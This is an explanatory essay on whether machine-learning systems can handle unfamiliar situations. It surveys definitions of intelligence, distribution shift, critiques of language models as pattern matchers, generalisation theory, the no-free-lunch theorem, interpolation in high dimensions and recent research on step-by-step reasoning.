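# Can machine-learning systems handle situations they have not seen before?

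## What researchers mean by intelligence and by a new situation

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Chatbots, image classifiers and much of the software in driverless cars are built this way. Researchers have long disagreed about how far such a program can go beyond its examples. The question matters in practice because any system in daily use will eventually meet a case that its makers did not plan for. The disagreement is also about what counts as intelligence. Many psychologists and computer scientists use the word to mean the ability to cope with new situations, and in that sense a machine that does well only in familiar situations is not intelligent.

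### Training, and what counts as new

An email spam filter is a predictive model, which is a system with parameters that a training procedure adjusts on examples until its predictions of the answer, label or next item are as accurate as possible. The filter's makers might collect a million old messages, each labelled "spam" or "wanted". The parameters are numbers that start out arbitrary, so the filter's first guesses are worthless. The training procedure feeds it a message, compares its guess with the label, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After enough rounds, most guesses are right. The makers then typically freeze the parameters and use the filter on unlabelled mail. Training begins in much the same way for language models, the systems behind chatbots, except that they predict the next word of a text rather than a label.

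Almost every message an email filter receives is new in the narrow sense that the filter has never processed that exact text. Researchers use the term generalisation for performing well on cases that were not among the training examples. Engineers estimate it by holding back some of the labelled mail during training and testing the filter on that mail afterwards. The score is a fair forecast only while future mail comes from the same training distribution, which is the range of situations, with their frequencies, that the training examples came from. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model trained on and those it now meets. An input is out of distribution if the training distribution would produce it rarely or never, so being out of distribution is a matter of degree.

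Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. Here, *x* stands for a message and *y* for its correct label.

- The inputs can change while the rule stays the same (*p(x)* moves, *p(y|x)* does not). The owner of the account moves to Brazil and half the mail is suddenly in Portuguese. A scam is still a scam, but the filter has met very little Portuguese. The textbook name is covariate shift.
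- The frequency of the outcomes can change (*p(y)* moves, *p(x|y)* does not), which is label shift. Suppose the phrase "invoice attached" occurs in 30% of spam and 5% of wanted mail. If a fifth of all mail is spam, a message with that phrase has a 60% chance of being spam. Now the email provider starts blocking most spam further upstream, so that only 2% of what reaches the filter is spam. The chance drops to 11%, although neither spam nor wanted mail looks any different from before. A filter that still works with 60% will bin these messages, and nearly nine in ten of them were wanted.
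- The rule linking the two can change (*p(y|x)* moves), which is concept shift. The owner starts planning a wedding, and offers from caterers, junk until last week, are now welcome. The messages are the same and the right answers are different.

Real shifts tend to mix these, but the distinction matters because they are detected differently. A check on the inputs alone can flag Portuguese text, because it looks unlike the training mail. The caterers' offers look exactly as they did before, so only feedback can reveal the change, such as the owner moving offers out of the junk folder.

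### What psychologists mean by intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reviews psychologists' definitions of human intelligence before proposing one for machines. Many of these definitions include coping with the unfamiliar. Linda Gottfredson's 1994 statement, signed by 52 experts, describes a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, problem-solving, abstract thought and the ability to "learn quickly and learn from experience". The American Psychological Association's 1995 report lists ways in which people differ, and puts the ability "to adapt effectively to the environment" near the top. James Drever, in a 1952 dictionary of psychology, called intelligence indefinable, then offered "the capacity to meet novel situations, or to learn to do so" as the least unsatisfactory attempt. Legg and Hutter conclude from this emphasis on learning and adapting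 that an intelligent being, on these definitions, can deal with a range of possibilities that nobody could fully anticipate.

Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence is the most useful idea from psychology here. Fluid intelligence is a flexible ability to deal with problems and complexity of any kind, while crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skills a person has built up. A teenager may match an adult in fluid intelligence but have far less crystallised intelligence, having had fewer years to build it. Most standard tests measure the two together, since they consist of one-off problems and don't track how the test-taker learns. Legg and Hutter contrast these static tests with dynamic ones, in which an examiner sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each, and looks at how the person's answers change. Dynamic tests are expensive and more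 open to examiner bias, and psychologists had not widely adopted them when Legg and Hutter wrote. When the test-taker is a machine, the examiner can be a program, which removes much of the difficulty.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the usual example of a machine with great skill and no ability to learn, which makes it a good test case for any of these definitions. Legg and Hutter remark that if somebody changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. In Cattell's terms, Deep Blue has crystallized intelligence but no fluid intelligence, and even crediting it with the former is slightly generous, because its programmers accumulated most of the knowledge it used.

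### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter compress the psychologists' definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turn the sentence into mathematics:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent, π, is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment, μ, is whatever supplies those observations and rewards, such as a chess match, a maze, or a game of guessing how two coins will land. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments where this total cannot exceed 1, so that no single environment can outweigh the rest. *E* is the set of all such environments that a computer could in principle simulate, and the sum covers all of them.

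The remaining term is the weight, 2 to the power of minus *K*(μ). *K* stands for Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth.

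Deep Blue scores badly under this formula. It does very well at chess, but chess carries little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in nearly every other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that scores a little in almost every environment. That learner keeps a table of which actions have worked after which observations, picks the action that looks best nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random.

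Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because *K* is not computable, and Legg and Hutter present Υ as a definition, not a practical test. Their decision to give simple environments more weight is more contentious. They justify it by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people say 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. If good guessing means preferring simple rules, then a measure of intelligence should reward agents for doing so. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to the razor. The objection is fair, because nothing guarantees that the environments an agent will face favour short programs. Two people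 who weighted environments differently could rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders.

### Adaptation under pressure: Wang

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", which emphasises the conditions a system works under. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains the terms. A system has insufficient knowledge and resources when it is finite, with limited storage and processing time; when it is open, meaning that nobody fixed the content of its tasks before building it; and when it works in real time. Such a system adapts by summarising its past experience to predict what is coming, and by dividing its limited resources among unlimited demands.

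As *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out, adaptation in this sense is more about effort than outcome. An intelligent system makes the most of its knowledge and resources, but may still fail. Although Legg and Hutter emphasize reward, they accept something close to this. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the money for every yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is answering yes without thinking, unaware that this yes will get him shot. A player who never spotted the pattern might say no and live, but nobody would call him the more intelligent of the two. A failure in an unfamiliar situation therefore counts against a system only if the information it had would have supported a better choice.

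Deep Blue has no intelligence at all by Wang's definition, because its designers fixed its one task in advance and its play does not draw on a growing experience of the world. A spam filter is harder to classify. During training it summarises past experience to predict future messages, but it stops learning from new messages once its makers freeze its parameters. The AI researcher Roger Schank's shorter definition, "Intelligence means getting better over time," gives the same result; it appears in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007).

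*Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, proposes that success at tasks should play a slightly larger part in defining intelligence, because people already use the word that way about animals and human experts. That seems right as a point about usage, since no one thinks a surgeon has lost her intelligence because she has stopped learning. Adaptation-based definitions have kept their appeal, though. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (October 2026) ties intelligence to the capacity of an "adaptive system" to acquire and use internal structure under limits of energy, time and memory. By this definition, a brittle policy is not intelligent, however many internal states it has.

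### Chollet's measure: how much skill for how much practice

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, started from a complaint about how his field kept score. Researchers measured skill at particular tasks, and skill is for sale: with enough training data, or enough knowledge that programmers put in by hand, a team can buy almost any level of performance on almost any single task. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. For each task the schema is

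$$\text{expected value of}\quad \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{difficulty of generalisation}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

and the full measure averages this over a stated range of tasks, with weights for how much each task matters.

Take two learners who study the same unfamiliar card game and reach the same standard, one after 10 hours and the other after 10,000. Suppose both began with general knowledge worth 10 hours of practice. The top of the fraction is the same for both. The bottom is 20 for the first and 10,010 for the second, so the first comes out about 500 times more intelligent at this task, with no difference whatever in how well they now play. A third learner also needs only 10 hours, but its programmers gave it knowledge of the game worth 10,000. Its denominator is 10,010 as well, and its speed earns it nothing. (Hours are only a stand-in here. Chollet counts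 information, and only information that is both relevant to the task and new to the learner, so that a fast learner does not pay for sitting through lessons it no longer needs.)

The difficulty of generalisation, in the numerator, is the least intuitive term. It measures how far the behaviour that suffices in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have been perfect in training. Chollet's example uses points on a line, where −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" is very short and fits both points, but it fails on a third point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stored the first two points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. If the simplest rule from training works unchanged in the test, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit.

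I think Legg and Hutter, who reward simple explanations, and Chollet, who warns against them, disagree less than they seem to. Legg and Hutter apply Occam's razor to hypotheses about the environment, and say explicitly that they do not mean the simplicity of a good solution. Chollet warns against keeping only the shortest behaviour that worked in the past, because that discards whatever the past did not require. A learner could favour simple hypotheses about the world and still keep its old data. They do disagree about scope. Legg and Hutter want one absolute scale for every possible agent, while Chollet thinks intelligence only makes sense relative to a range of tasks, and chooses human ones.

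Chollet writes of Deep Blue that "High skill is not high intelligence", and his formal definitions separate the two. A training algorithm that turns experience of a game into a program for playing it is the "intelligent system". The finished network is a "skill program", which is a product of intelligence but has none itself. This division is less clear now than it was in 2019, because a language model with frozen parameters can often learn a new task from examples or feedback in its input, which is known as in-context learning. Chollet's definitions partly allow for this, since a skill program may keep a working memory and adapt within its task. But it is no longer safe to assume that a system with fixed parameters does not learn.

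Chollet also grades generalisation by how far the new situation lies from the old ones:

- No generalisation at all: a noughts-and-crosses program that has worked through every possible position faces no uncertainty, so there is nothing to generalise to.
- Local generalisation, or robustness: the system handles new cases from a known distribution that its training examples covered densely. His example is a classifier that tells cats from dogs in photographs it has not processed before.
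- Broad generalisation, or flexibility: it handles a whole family of related tasks without further human help, including situations its creators could not have foreseen. A domestic robot that enters a stranger's kitchen and makes a cup of coffee would qualify.
- Extreme generalisation: it handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything it has met. In 2019 Chollet's only examples were biological, with humans foremost.

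Seven years ago he judged that machine learning had been concerned with local generalisation since the 1950s, and that arguably no existing system had achieved broad generalisation. The evidence since then needs weighing case by case.

At any of these levels, a situation may be new to the system, with nothing like it in the training data, but familiar to the people who built the system. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles of the sort found in intelligence tests. The particular puzzles were new to the program, but Evans knew the type well and had written a method for solving it into the code, so in Chollet's view it was Evans who passed the test. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware" generalisation for the more demanding case, in which neither the system nor its developers have encountered the situation. Developers who know the test tasks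 can prepare for each one, however many there are. The remedy is to keep the tasks secret, as Chollet did with part of ARC, the set of grid puzzles he built on this definition.

### Definitions that do not require learning

Not everyone considers learning central to intelligence. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1968 that AI was about getting machines to do things that would require intelligence if people did them, which defines AI entirely by performance. Recent definitions of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, often also focus on performance, but across a wide range of tasks. Google DeepMind's research statement of 2025 describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". OpenAI's charter defines it in economic terms, as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most of the work people get paid for. A machine that started with all of those skills and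 never learned anything again could in principle meet either definition, although much paid work involves dealing with new situations. Deep Blue would fail both because it had only one skill, not because it could not learn.

It can make sense to judge a system by its performance. Someone who needs a tumour found on a scan does not care how efficiently the software learned to find it. Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when the task as specified really is the end goal. But a buyer cannot tell from a skill score how the system will perform if the task changes.

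Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a route between the two camps. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they borrow the list of what to test from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a descendant of Cattell's distinction. That theory arranges human abilities in three layers, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains: a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and memory beneath it, and dozens of narrow ones at the base. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities and give each 10% of the total. GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, of 2025, scored 57%. Those totals are no guide to later models, but the detail shows how the definition treats learning:

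| Ability | Share of the total | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| Mathematics | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| of which adaptation | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory storage | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On-the-spot reasoning, also called fluid intelligence, means solving novel problems without relying exclusively on habits and schemas learned earlier. The "adaptation" entry, worth one point out of 100, tests whether a system can infer an unstated sorting rule only from being told whether it is right or wrong. This is about as close as the list comes to Wang's idea. Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. A system that scored zero on adaptation and long-term memory storage but full marks on everything else would get 89%. So under this definition, a highly skilled machine that does not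 learn falls slightly short of AGI.

Adding up scores for separate abilities may not be the right way to measure intelligence. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* points out that in people, an extreme deficit in one broad ability usually impairs functioning as a whole. This is a reason to require adequacy in every ability, rather than let skill in mathematics make up for amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether performing well when prompted is enough or whether the system must act on its own initiative.

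Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, raise a more radical objection from philosophy. They deny that there is any single scale of intelligence on which to place a system. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are indefinitely many kinds of goal and environment, and no neutral way to list or weight them, so they argue that two equally plausible formulas can give very different scores. Any weighting of fluid against crystallised intelligence would also be arbitrary. On their view, Deep Blue has some intelligence over a very narrow range, and it is a mistake to ask how much it has overall.

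Chollet can answer part of this objection, because he openly bases his weights on the range of human tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would reply that the human range is a parochial choice, since apes and octopuses get by in their own environments without it. Experiments will not settle that disagreement, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel's practical advice holds on any of these definitions. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", combining superhuman ability with baffling errors, sometimes within one domain. A bizarre mistake on a single task therefore does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not prove that people lack it. Nor does a high IQ test score show that a machine has the wider abilities that tend to accompany such a score in humans.

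### Four questions to ask of any case

Researchers have not agreed on a definition, but judging particular systems does not require one. When a trained system meets something unfamiliar, the same four questions cover what matters under each definition.

1. What was new? The inputs may have changed, or the frequency of the outcomes, or the rule that links them. The situation may have been new to the system alone or to its developers as well. With a language model that has trained on a large part of the public internet this is often hard to establish, because the supposedly new problem may have been in the training text.

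2. Did the system notice? No claim about awareness is involved. The question is whether anything in its behaviour marked the situation as unusual: a drop in stated confidence, a request for help, a safe stop. A system can fail and flag the failure, or fail while reporting high confidence, and the second is usually the more dangerous.

3. Did it adapt? If performance recovered, it matters how much new experience that took and who did the work. A system that searches, reasons or retrains on a new problem while solving it has adapted in Wang's sense and in Chollet's. If engineers collected fresh data and trained the model again, most of the adapting was theirs.

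4. What explains the result? A failure may come from gaps in the training data, from the training method, or from the design of the model. It may also come from a test that withheld information which any solver would have needed, as with the thirteenth banknote. Successes need the same scrutiny, because a developer may have solved the problem in advance, or an easier rule than the intended one may have been enough to pass.

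## The claim that predictive models only reuse patterns they have seen

Some researchers hold that any model trained to predict can only do pattern matching, answering by likeness to cases it has seen before without working out what the present case requires. On this view, it succeeds on familiar material and fails on the rest. People who say this often mean different things. Some are talking about what a language model stores, some about the kind of function that any neural network fits to its data, and some about whether the next word is worth predicting at all. A reply to one of these claims may not answer the others.

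### Stitching stored text together

The best-known image for this claim is the parrot in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", guided by probabilities about how the forms combine and "without any reference to meaning". The paper argues that the training text consists of form alone. People who talk to each other share background knowledge and guess at each other's intentions, and the training procedure supplies neither. Readers mistake fluent output for understanding because they fill in the meaning themselves. In a 2021 interview with Tech Brew, Emily Bender said that the patterns come from the training data and that the model, in use, "reproduces those patterns".

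Much of this argument is about meaning rather than novelty. A pocket calculator does not intend to communicate, yet it can multiply pairs of numbers that nobody has multiplied before. Bender, Gebru and colleagues also make the stronger claim that no "model of the world" lies behind the text, which researchers can check by looking for internal maps inside trained networks.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on automated planning at Arizona State University, makes a version of this claim that is easier to test. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he says that language models do "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns the record it stored, a language model builds a likely continuation word by word, so it isn't guaranteed to reproduce even a memorised text correctly. The same process produces both its inventions and its errors.

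Kambhampati's group tested GPT-4 on Blocks World, a standard exercise in planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks. It produced correct plans about 30% of the time, better than GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The improvement could have come from better planning or from having more examples to draw on. To tell which, the group renamed the objects and actions but kept the logic of the problems the same. Ordinary planning programs still solved the renamed problems, but GPT-4's accuracy collapsed. Kambhampati compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may have revealed something about a candidate when it was new, but now mostly shows whether the candidate has practised.

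The renaming test is a good one because it changes only the names in a problem, though the model it tested dates from 2023. Kambhampati's argument about fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of examples for a new task, is harder to accept. He allows that fine-tuning might raise the scores, but says this would only convert planning into retrieval. If every improvement counts as retrieval, no score could count against his claim. The claim needs an independent sign of retrieval, such as a sharp drop in scores after renaming, and the absence of that sign has to count against it.

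### Curves fitted to data

François Chollet's version of the claim covers image classifiers as well as chatbots. In their 2025 textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he and Matthew Watson describe deep learning models as "big, parametric curves fitted to large datasets". They think a trained model interpolates on a vast scale, estimating values between known ones as someone might guess the temperature at noon from readings at eleven and one. They call such a model an "interpolative database". They also call it static because its parameters don't change after training, though in-context learning makes that description less apt.

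The book's Japanese edition came out in March 2026, and Mynavi News' *生成AIはなぜ単純な質問を間違えるのか* (2026) quotes it at length. The book argues that whether a language model can solve a problem depends entirely on how familiar the problem is, not how complex, so even a simple problem will defeat the model if it is new. One example is an image classifier that labels a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. The book acknowledges that larger models score better on tests that resemble memory tests, but denies that size removes the limit. It recommends combining neural networks with methods that handle discrete steps, as ordinary programs do.

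This is the latest statement of Chollet's view in print. In October 2026, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* reprinted a harsher remark, that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, but it comes from an older podcast.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks alone are not enough. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. Its developers reported that it could multiply numbers of more than eight digits. Marcus thought they had run the right test but drawn the wrong conclusion, because the model still got products wrong. The product of 47,323 and 19,223 is always 909,690,029, with "no partial credit for coming close". One would expect near misses from a fitted curve, but they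 don't prove that the model is only fitting one, since people who know the rule for long multiplication also make mistakes when they do it in their heads. The pattern of the errors therefore matters more than the fact that they occur.

By late 2026 Marcus was making a different criticism. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he told the Spanish interviewer Gustavo Entrala in November that companies have surrounded their models with conventional programming since late 2023, and that nobody wants to admit it. This surrounding software, usually called the harness, gives the model observations, keeps its notes or memory, and carries out its actions. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of its programming assistant, Claude Code. It had more than 500,000 lines, and one university study estimated that 98.4% of them were infrastructure around a simple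 loop in which the model requests something and the program does it.

Marcus regards such systems as a vindication of the hybrid of networks and symbolic rules that he has long recommended. The line count is weak support for that, because it measures where the programmers' effort went, not how much each part contributes to the system's performance. Infobae itself credits the model with the expertise, and the harness with permissions, tools and memory. But Marcus's position is now compatible with very good results from complete systems, as long as the network did not achieve them alone. Testing his position therefore requires finding out which part of the system produced them.

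### Predicting the wrong thing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to what the networks learn to predict, not to the networks themselves. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that language models are very limited and are not a viable path to systems with human-like intelligence. In June he had been slightly milder, allowing that better language models could be one path, but "it's kind of a slow way" (Observer, *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race*, 2026). He does not deny that language models are useful or that they handle sequences of symbols well, according to Dina's account of a July conference, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

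Yann LeCun's main argument is about where knowledge comes from. In Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he estimates that a typical language model trains on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 400,000 years to read at twelve hours a day. A four-year-old has still taken in more raw data through sight and touch. If most knowledge about cups, stairs and falling objects is never written down, a model that predicted text perfectly would still lack it. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs to build world models, which are internal representations of how a domain is arranged and how it changes. His proposed design, JEPA, builds such a representation and makes its predictions within it instead of guessing the next word.

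LeCun's alternative would still predict, learn from examples and face unfamiliar situations of its own. His version of the claim is therefore narrower than the other two, although he sometimes endorses those as well. In the same interview, he calls today's systems giant memories with retrieval that do not invent new solutions. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a related criticism in a position paper that The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* describes. He thinks language models can deduce and generalise from examples but fail to invent a cause for which no wording exists yet. He too recommends world models, in which a system could try out actions and see what would have happened.

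Investors have bet just over a billion dollars on the argument by funding AMI Labs, but their investment is not evidence for it. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 overview of the dissenters, observes that enlarging language models keeps working and that there is little hard evidence it will soon stop. LeCun could still be right about human-level intelligence, but his version of the argument makes few definite predictions about any particular test, least of all one made of symbols.

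### What a low error rate guarantees

Behind all the versions stands a piece of statistics that nobody disputes. Suppose the makers of a spam filter choose among *M* candidate rules by trying each one on *n* labelled messages. A bad rule might look good by luck. If the messages are independent random draws from some distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the candidates satisfies

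$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With a million candidate rules, 100,000 messages and δ at 1%, the last term is just under 0.01. So a filter that misjudged 2% of its training messages will, with 99% confidence, misjudge no more than about 3% of new ones. More examples shrink the margin further. Neural networks choose among far more than a million rules, and theorists use other tools to analyze them. But all the classical analyses assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, as Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) note in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*.

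The premise matters because "true error" means the average error over that distribution, so common messages count for more than rare ones. Suppose 1% of the training mail was in Portuguese and the filter gets every Portuguese message wrong. That adds one percentage point to its error, for a total of 2%. If the owner moves to Brazil and half the mail is in Portuguese, the error rate jumps to about 50%, although the filter has not changed. If the training mail had contained no Portuguese, the 2% would not measure how well the filter handles Portuguese, and nothing during training would have pushed the parameters towards getting it right.

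Suppose a learner can only fit straight lines, and its examples are points on the curve *y* = *x*² with *x* between 0 and 1. The line with the smallest average squared error over that range is *y* = *x* − 1/6, which is never off by more than 1/6 there. At *x* = 3, the true value is 9 but the line gives about 2.8, an error of about 6.2. More examples between 0 and 1 would not help, because the best line would stay the same. A learner that could also fit parabolas would recover *x*² exactly from the same examples and be right at every *x*, including *x* = 3.

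So the training data did not settle what would happen at 3. The kinds of curve that each learner was prepared to consider did.

### No free lunch

Computer scientists have formalized this observation as the no-free-lunch theorem, and a small example illustrates most of it. A learner is given three yes-or-no facts about each email: whether the sender is known, whether there is a link, and whether there is an attachment. These facts define eight kinds of email. The learner has seen six of them with their correct labels and must label the other two. Each of those two could be spam or wanted, so four complete labellings fit everything the learner has seen. The table shows how two learners that make opposite guesses about the second unseen kind would score under each labelling.

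| Correct labels of the two unseen kinds | Learner guessing "spam, spam" | Learner guessing "spam, wanted" |
|---|---|---|
| spam, spam | 100% | 50% |
| spam, wanted | 50% | 100% |
| wanted, spam | 50% | 0% |
| wanted, wanted | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Any other pair of guesses also averages 50%, whether the learner chose it by studying the six labels or by tossing a coin. If all four labellings are equally likely, no learning method does better on average than any other on cases it has not seen.

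How a learner handles cases beyond its data therefore depends on its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of rule it tends to adopt when several fit the data. More than one rule fit the data in the case of the leopard-print sofa. Leopards in photographs generally have both spots and the body of a big cat, so a classifier can recognize them by either feature, and only something with the spots but not the body will show which one it used. Chollet and Watson attribute the mistake to a lack of sofas in the training pictures. Adding sofas would probably have helped, but so would using a learner with a stronger preference for shape.

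The theorem applies to every learner, including people, who can generalise, so it does not prove that machines cannot. A child who recognises a dog of an unfamiliar breed has gone beyond the evidence. Across all the logically possible worlds, in most of which the labels follow no pattern, the child would average 50%. The child does well in the actual world because human expectations suit it. The theorem rules out learning without assumptions, but it does not settle whether the assumptions a network acquires from its design and training are good ones. That has to be tested, and the answer may differ from one network to the next.

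The people in this dispute mostly disagree about which of two ways to improve the models. Chollet, Marcus and LeCun want to change the bias, though in different ways. The other approach is to collect enough data that fewer situations are unfamiliar. Andrew Ho, who recently left OpenAI because he thinks language models generalise poorly, has taken this approach. The Decoder reports that he expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data. Such data could make the models much more useful without making them better at handling situations the data still leave out.

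### What "interpolation" could mean

The straight line fails outside the range of its examples, and a reader might naturally picture larger models the same way, as reliable between known cases and unreliable beyond them. "Between" has an obvious meaning when a model has only one input. When there are many, it usually means inside the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training examples. For nails in a board, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines interpolation as making predictions inside the hull and extrapolation as making them outside it, after a search of the machine-learning literature found no existing definition.

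Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) showed in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that networks hardly ever interpolate by this definition. A new example falls outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training example in at least one direction, and each added measurement creates more directions. For points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, the number of examples needed to keep new points inside the hull is roughly 2^(*d*/2)/*d*. That is about 50 examples for 20 dimensions, 670,000 for 50 and 11 trillion for 100. A photograph from CIFAR, a standard collection of small colour images, has 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel.

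Balestriero and colleagues found that most test pictures still fell outside the hull of the training pictures after a trained network had converted each picture into a short list of features, unless they used only a few of the features. Their network described each picture by 512 numbers. They picked some of the 512 at random and measured the share of test pictures from ImageNet, a much larger collection, that lay inside the hull. The share was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Since such networks classify pictures well, the researchers concluded that falling outside the hull does not mean a network will perform badly, and that the field needs a better geometric definition of extrapolation.

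Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputed the first half of that claim. He used a second network to compress the activity of a classifier's last hidden layer and found that this activity varies in only a few dimensions, and in fewer for better classifiers. Most test pictures do lie inside the hull in that compressed space. But he also found that being inside the hull does not seem to be what matters, so the two sides agree on the point most relevant here.

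These results refute the slogan, but they do not show that networks can handle unfamiliar situations, because the test pictures came from the same distribution as the training pictures. A photograph can lie outside the hull and still be ordinary. The statistical argument does not depend on the hull, so these results do not affect it.

Chollet's version has to give "interpolation" another meaning. The obvious candidate is that the model treats a new case like the training cases it most resembles, judged by the features the model has learned. This may well be true, but it is nearly impossible to falsify unless someone specifies in advance what counts as resemblance. Otherwise, a critic can always say after seeing the result that a solved problem must have resembled something in the training data and that an unsolved one must not have. Renaming the blocks in a planning problem avoids this difficulty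 because the experimenter decides beforehand what stays the same.

### When stitching amounts to reasoning

A language model learns by imitating text one token at a time, and it is not obvious why this should ever produce more than imitation. In October 2026, Nadgir and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania offered an explanation. They treat pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning as two ends of a spectrum, and argue that the structure of the training text determines where on it a model ends up.

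If each token in a worked solution depends only on the previous *c* tokens, each stretch of *c* tokens is like a square on a board, and adding a token is a move to the next square. With an alphabet of two tokens and a *c* of four, there are 16 squares and 32 possible moves. Mathematicians call this board a de Bruijn graph, and a complete solution is a path across it. A model that has learned every move can combine them into paths that were not in its training text.

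There are far fewer moves than complete solutions. Take a task with 20 steps and two valid moves at each, where no choice restricts the later ones. It has 40 moves and 2²⁰ solutions (slightly over a million). Nadgir and colleagues prove that if |*E*| is the number of moves, a random sample of |*E*|/ε solutions is enough, on average, to contain every move needed for all but a fraction ε of the solutions. For the 20-step task and an ε of 5%, that is at most 800 examples. This works because the sample will almost certainly include the common moves, and few solutions need the rare moves it may miss. They also prove that, on suitably built boards, the short solutions contain every move that the long ones use.

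They then trained transformers, the neural network design behind today's language models, on artificial boards of this kind. The number of examples the networks needed grew in proportion to the number of moves, as the theory predicts. In the most extreme case a network trained on one path in a hundred billion and could reproduce over 95% of them. (The criterion was lenient. A path counted if the network gave it at least a tenth of the probability it would have if all paths were equally likely.)

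A further experiment used real algebra. The team fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 50,000 equations such as −4(2*x* + 13) + 10 = −122. Some copies learned to give the answer directly. Others learned to list the operations ("subtract 10 from both sides"), and others again to write out the current equation after every operation, so that each step depended only on the line before it. Their accuracy on new equations was as follows:

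| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 56.4% |
| Operations, without the intermediate equations | 58.7% |
| Operations, with the current equation after each one | 97.3% |

Listing only the operations barely helped. The steps written by the model that did this had little to do with its answers, and about a sixth of its correct answers followed incorrect steps. The model that wrote out each equation never reached a correct answer through incorrect steps, except when the experimenters interfered.

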